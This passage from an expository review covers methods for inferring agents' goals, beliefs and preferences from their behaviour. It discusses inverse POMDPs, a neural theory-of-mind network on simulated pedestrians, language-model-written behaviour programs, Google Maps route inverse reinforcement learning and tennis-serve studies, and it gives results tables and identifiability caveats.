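Learning the planner could lead to better inferences about the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But a trainable network only approximates a planner, and its approximation errors far outweighed the benefit. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, programs would need to combine flexible learning with what psychologists already know about human biases.

Work on the problem has continued since these two papers. Skalse and Abate's later proofs explain why even a nearly correct planner can be risky. One more recent project gives its program the agents' true beliefs during training, and another predicts behaviour without inferring a goal.

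### Recovering beliefs

An animal that seldom checks a feeder may think the feeder refills slowly, or may dislike the walk. Zhengwei Wu, Paul Schrater and Xaq Pitkow (2018) addressed this kind of ambiguity in *Inverse POMDP* (POMDP stands for partially observable MDP). Their method uses what an agent senses and does to estimate its assumptions about the task, its rewards and costs, and its beliefs from moment to moment. They tested it on simulated foragers whose wrong assumptions about the task made them perform suboptimally, and it recovered those assumptions and the foragers' changing beliefs.

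The method requires the agent to act rationally given its own model of the task. The experimenter must know what the agent sensed and what form its model takes, so that only some parameters remain to be estimated, such as how quickly the agent thinks food reappears. These requirements are reasonable in a laboratory, where the experimenter designed the task and controls the cues, but an observer in the street rarely knows what a passer-by has noticed.

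In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) used labels instead. They simulated pedestrians on a map with 24 destinations of six kinds, such as places to eat or attend a class. Every destination was open, but some agents wrongly believed up to five were closed. On each trip, an agent chose a kind of place according to its preferences, picked one of that kind it believed was open, and took a nearly shortest path there. They trained a neural network on 2,040 trips by 15 agents, along with each agent's true preferences, beliefs and goal. In the tests, they gave it only the agent's past trips and part of the current one.

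This table gives the percentage of trips on which the network's first guess at the goal was right. It also includes results for a Bayesian inverse-planning model that used the agent's past visits and a good approximation of the simulator's rule for walking. Random guessing would score about 4 per cent.

| What was new in the test | Network, half the path | Inverse planning, half the path | Network, whole path |
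|---|---|---|---|
| Only the trips | 36.3 | 34.8 | 55.6 |
| The agents | 36.1 | 40.4 | 56.9 |
| The combination of false beliefs | 34.4 | 34.0 | 51.9 |
| Both | 38.0 | 39.8 | 55.9 |

The network did about as well with new agents as with familiar ones, and new false beliefs made little difference. But all the agents moved on the same map by the same rules, so this is evidence of transfer to new agents, not to a new environment. Inverse planning reached 93 per cent on familiar agents after the whole path, when the agent was standing at its goal. The network did much worse at that point, partly because it averages over all the steps in a path, which gives the last one little weight.

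Its inferences about beliefs were much poorer. It correctly inferred whether the agent thought a destination was open or closed 76 per cent of the time. But since no agent thought more than five of the 24 destinations were closed, always answering "open" would be right at least 79 per cent of the time. Doering and colleagues therefore give more weight to the F1 score for closed destinations, which combines the share of them the network finds with how often it is right when it answers "closed". The network scored 33 per cent, which it could get by finding a third of the closed destinations and being right in a third of its "closed" answers.

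When Doering and colleagues removed the part of the network that infers beliefs, its accuracy about goals changed by less than one percentage point. When they edited the network's estimate of what an agent wanted, the predicted destinations moved strongly towards the new kind of place. But when they edited its estimate of the agent's beliefs to mark the actual goal as closed, the probability of that goal fell by only about 1.5 points for familiar agents and 2.4 for new ones. It should have fallen to zero, because agents in the simulation never set out for a place they think is closed.

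This network's predictions gave no reason to suspect that its account of beliefs was so weak. Doering and colleagues could detect this weakness only because they had programmed the beliefs themselves. They do not claim that the beliefs would be identifiable without labels, and no such labels exist for real pedestrians.

### Short programs instead of goals

Predicting what someone will do next may not require inferring their goal. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that much everyday behaviour follows scripts, such as waiting for the green light and then crossing. Its system shows a language model the first steps of an agent's path and prompts it to write short Python programs that could have produced those steps.

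The system then weighs these programs by Bayes' rule. Each program predicts one action at every step. That action gets probability 1 − ε, and the other actions share ε equally. With six possible actions and ε = 0.1, the observed action has probability 0.9 under a program that predicted it and 0.02 under one that didn't, so a single such step shifts the odds between the two programs by a factor of 45.

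The first two rows of this table give the percentage of correct predictions over roughly the next ten actions in a grid where agents walk around and carry coloured blocks. The third row covers only the next action, in a household simulator where language models control the agents. Each figure is for the best version of the method.

| Who is acting | Programs | Language model asked directly | Inverse planning with a language model |
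|---|---|---|---|
| Agents following ten hand-written scripts | 52.2 | 34.0 | 20.2 |
| People acting out the same scripts | 32.9 | 17.6 | 15.6 |
| Household agents | 53.7 | 33.3 | 5.0 |

The programs clearly did best, but this is poor evidence against inverse planning in general. Guessing would score about 17 per cent on the grid and 5 per cent in the household, so the inverse-planning system did no better than chance in the last two rows. It scored zero throughout with two of the three small language models that Jha and colleagues tried, which suggests it wasn't working properly with them.

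Jha and colleagues also asked 25 people to predict the actions of others on the grid, and report that, on average, the programs predicted the next step as accurately as these people did. The programs did better on some repetitive routines, such as moving up when possible and otherwise down. People were much better at predicting someone who was moving all the pink blocks to a corner, where it helps to recognize the person's goal.

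To test prediction in a changed environment, Jha and colleagues watched a scripted agent for 20 steps, moved it to a different grid, and predicted its next ten actions with the programs they already had. Accuracy fell but remained higher than that of the other methods.

Two of their scripted agents show how a program can predict well and still be wrong about the cause. One follows the outer wall clockwise, while the other plans a route from corner to corner in the same order, with a penalty for stepping on coloured blocks. If there are no blocks along the wall, the two agents take almost the same path, and a program written for either would predict both. If there is a block by the wall, the first agent walks over it and the second goes around.

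Jha and colleagues suggest that if beliefs are dispositions to act, then inferring an agent's program amounts to inferring its beliefs. Even if they are right, an observer would still need to see the two patrols in a second environment, because the patrols have different dispositions that she can't tell apart on a grid with a clear border.

### Drivers' routes

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning outside the laboratory. According to Rawat and Rust, it used 110 million trips to estimate a reward function with 360 million parameters, reflecting how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting policy improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent worldwide.

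Much of the difficulty was computational, since the road network has hundreds of millions of states. Planners that use only a single best route need little computation, while policies that allow for random choices are more robust but need a lot. The method combines the two, and engineers can trade computation against performance by changing how far ahead it plans.

This is a substantial gain for a system that recommends routes, but it doesn't show whether the 360 million numbers describe travellers' preferences correctly, because nobody recorded why they chose their routes. Suppose drivers avoid a street that is steep and also passes a school. The reward function could penalise the hill or the school traffic, and the recommendations would be the same. If the school closed, only the second version would recommend the street again. A company that keeps collecting trips could correct the mistake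 later, but anyone who had used the model to estimate how much drivers dislike hills would already have the wrong answer.

### Tennis servers

Rawat and Rust's example of the tennis server comes from *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024), which concentrates on ten pairings of top male players. Economists can infer the server's beliefs by assuming that he wants to win. On each serve, he aims left, right or at the receiver's body. Winning the service game is presumably worth the same to him wherever he aims, which avoids the problem of state-dependent utility.

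The unknowns are the server's beliefs about how likely a serve in each direction is to go in, and how likely he is to win the rally if it does. There would still be too many to estimate separately for every score, so Anderson and colleagues assume that they depend in a simple way on the score, the direction and the directions of earlier serves. This leaves 32 numbers to estimate.

They tried three planners. In the first, the server thinks only about the current serve. In the second, he thinks about the whole point, including the second serve he gets if the first misses. In the third, he plans for the whole service game. The table compares how many games four of the servers won with how many they would expect to win according to the beliefs estimated under two of these planners.

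| Server and receiver | Games won (%) | Expected, if he plans for the point (%) | Expected, if he plans for the game (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murray to Djokovic | 72.1 | 71.8 | 58.4 |
| Nadal to Federer | 78.6 | 80.7 | 64.1 |
| Agassi to Sampras | 87.4 | 85.3 | 71.5 |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 82.9 | 85.0 | 79.7 |

Murray appears to be badly pessimistic about his serve against Djokovic if we assume he plans for the whole game, but the same serves imply that his overall expectations are about right if we assume he plans one point at a time.

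The difference arises because the model estimates that servers choose with little randomness. To explain a server who varies his direction, it therefore adjusts his inferred beliefs until the directions seem about equally good to him. The estimated randomness was lowest for the planner that looks furthest ahead, which fitted best for only one of the ten pairings. Planning for the point fitted best for four pairings, planning for the serve for three, and a purely statistical description of the serves for the other two.

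Anderson and colleagues conclude that the players' main problem is mistaken beliefs rather than poor planning. They calculate that Nadal could raise his share of service games won against Djokovic from 71 to about 92 per cent by choosing better serve directions, at least until Djokovic noticed and adapted. No one has tested this on a court. There is also no record of what Nadal believed, so the comparison with actual results tests whether the estimated beliefs are accurate, not whether he held them. The models also use a single set of probabilities to explain both where a server aims and what happens next, so the estimated "beliefs" come partly from the results of the serves.

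Researchers also disagree about whether there is a mistake to explain. A server who mixes his directions optimally wins equally often with each, since otherwise he could gain by using the better one more. In *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) examined nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates fit this prediction very closely, and women's somewhat less closely. Anderson and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to the influence of earlier serves. When they left that influence out of their test, they found unequal win rates for only two of the ten pairings.

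The assumption that players care only about winning is open to doubt as well. Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, used data from the same match-charting project to study how much risk servers take. A riskier serve misses more often but is harder to return, while a safer one leads to more rallies. In Dupuy's model, the server maximises

P(winning the point) + δ × P(winning it through a rally)

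where δ measures how much he enjoys winning rallies. The estimate of δ was positive for 119 of 151 players, and statistically significant for 76 of those. On average, this taste cost players 0.4 percentage points in their chance of winning a point on serve, which Dupuy calculates would amount to $33,000 in expected prize money at the 2025 US Open.

These estimates assume that players choose perfectly given what they want, and also depend on assumptions about how the chance of winning changes with risk. Under the first assumption alone, the choices establish a positive δ for only eight players.

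In an invented example, a safe second serve wins 50 of every 100 points, 40 of them through rallies, and a riskier serve wins 51, 36 of them through rallies. A player always chooses the safe serve. He may enjoy rallies, in which case δ, the extra value he places on winning a point through a rally, is at least 0.01/0.04, or 0.25. Or he may care only about winning and wrongly think that the riskier serve wins 49. An earlier study by Franc Klaassen and Jan Magnus treated such choices as slight inefficiency, which attributes them to errors in planning.

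Anderson and colleagues study direction and Dupuy studies risk, so both could be right. But both start with a player who wins less often than he could. Anderson and colleagues hold his desires fixed and infer that his beliefs are wrong, while Dupuy assumes that he judges the odds correctly and infers an extra desire. More records of the same matches wouldn't settle which explanation is right for a particular player, but showing him the true odds might help. If he believed them, a player who had misjudged the riskier serve would start using it, while one who enjoyed rallies would carry on as before.
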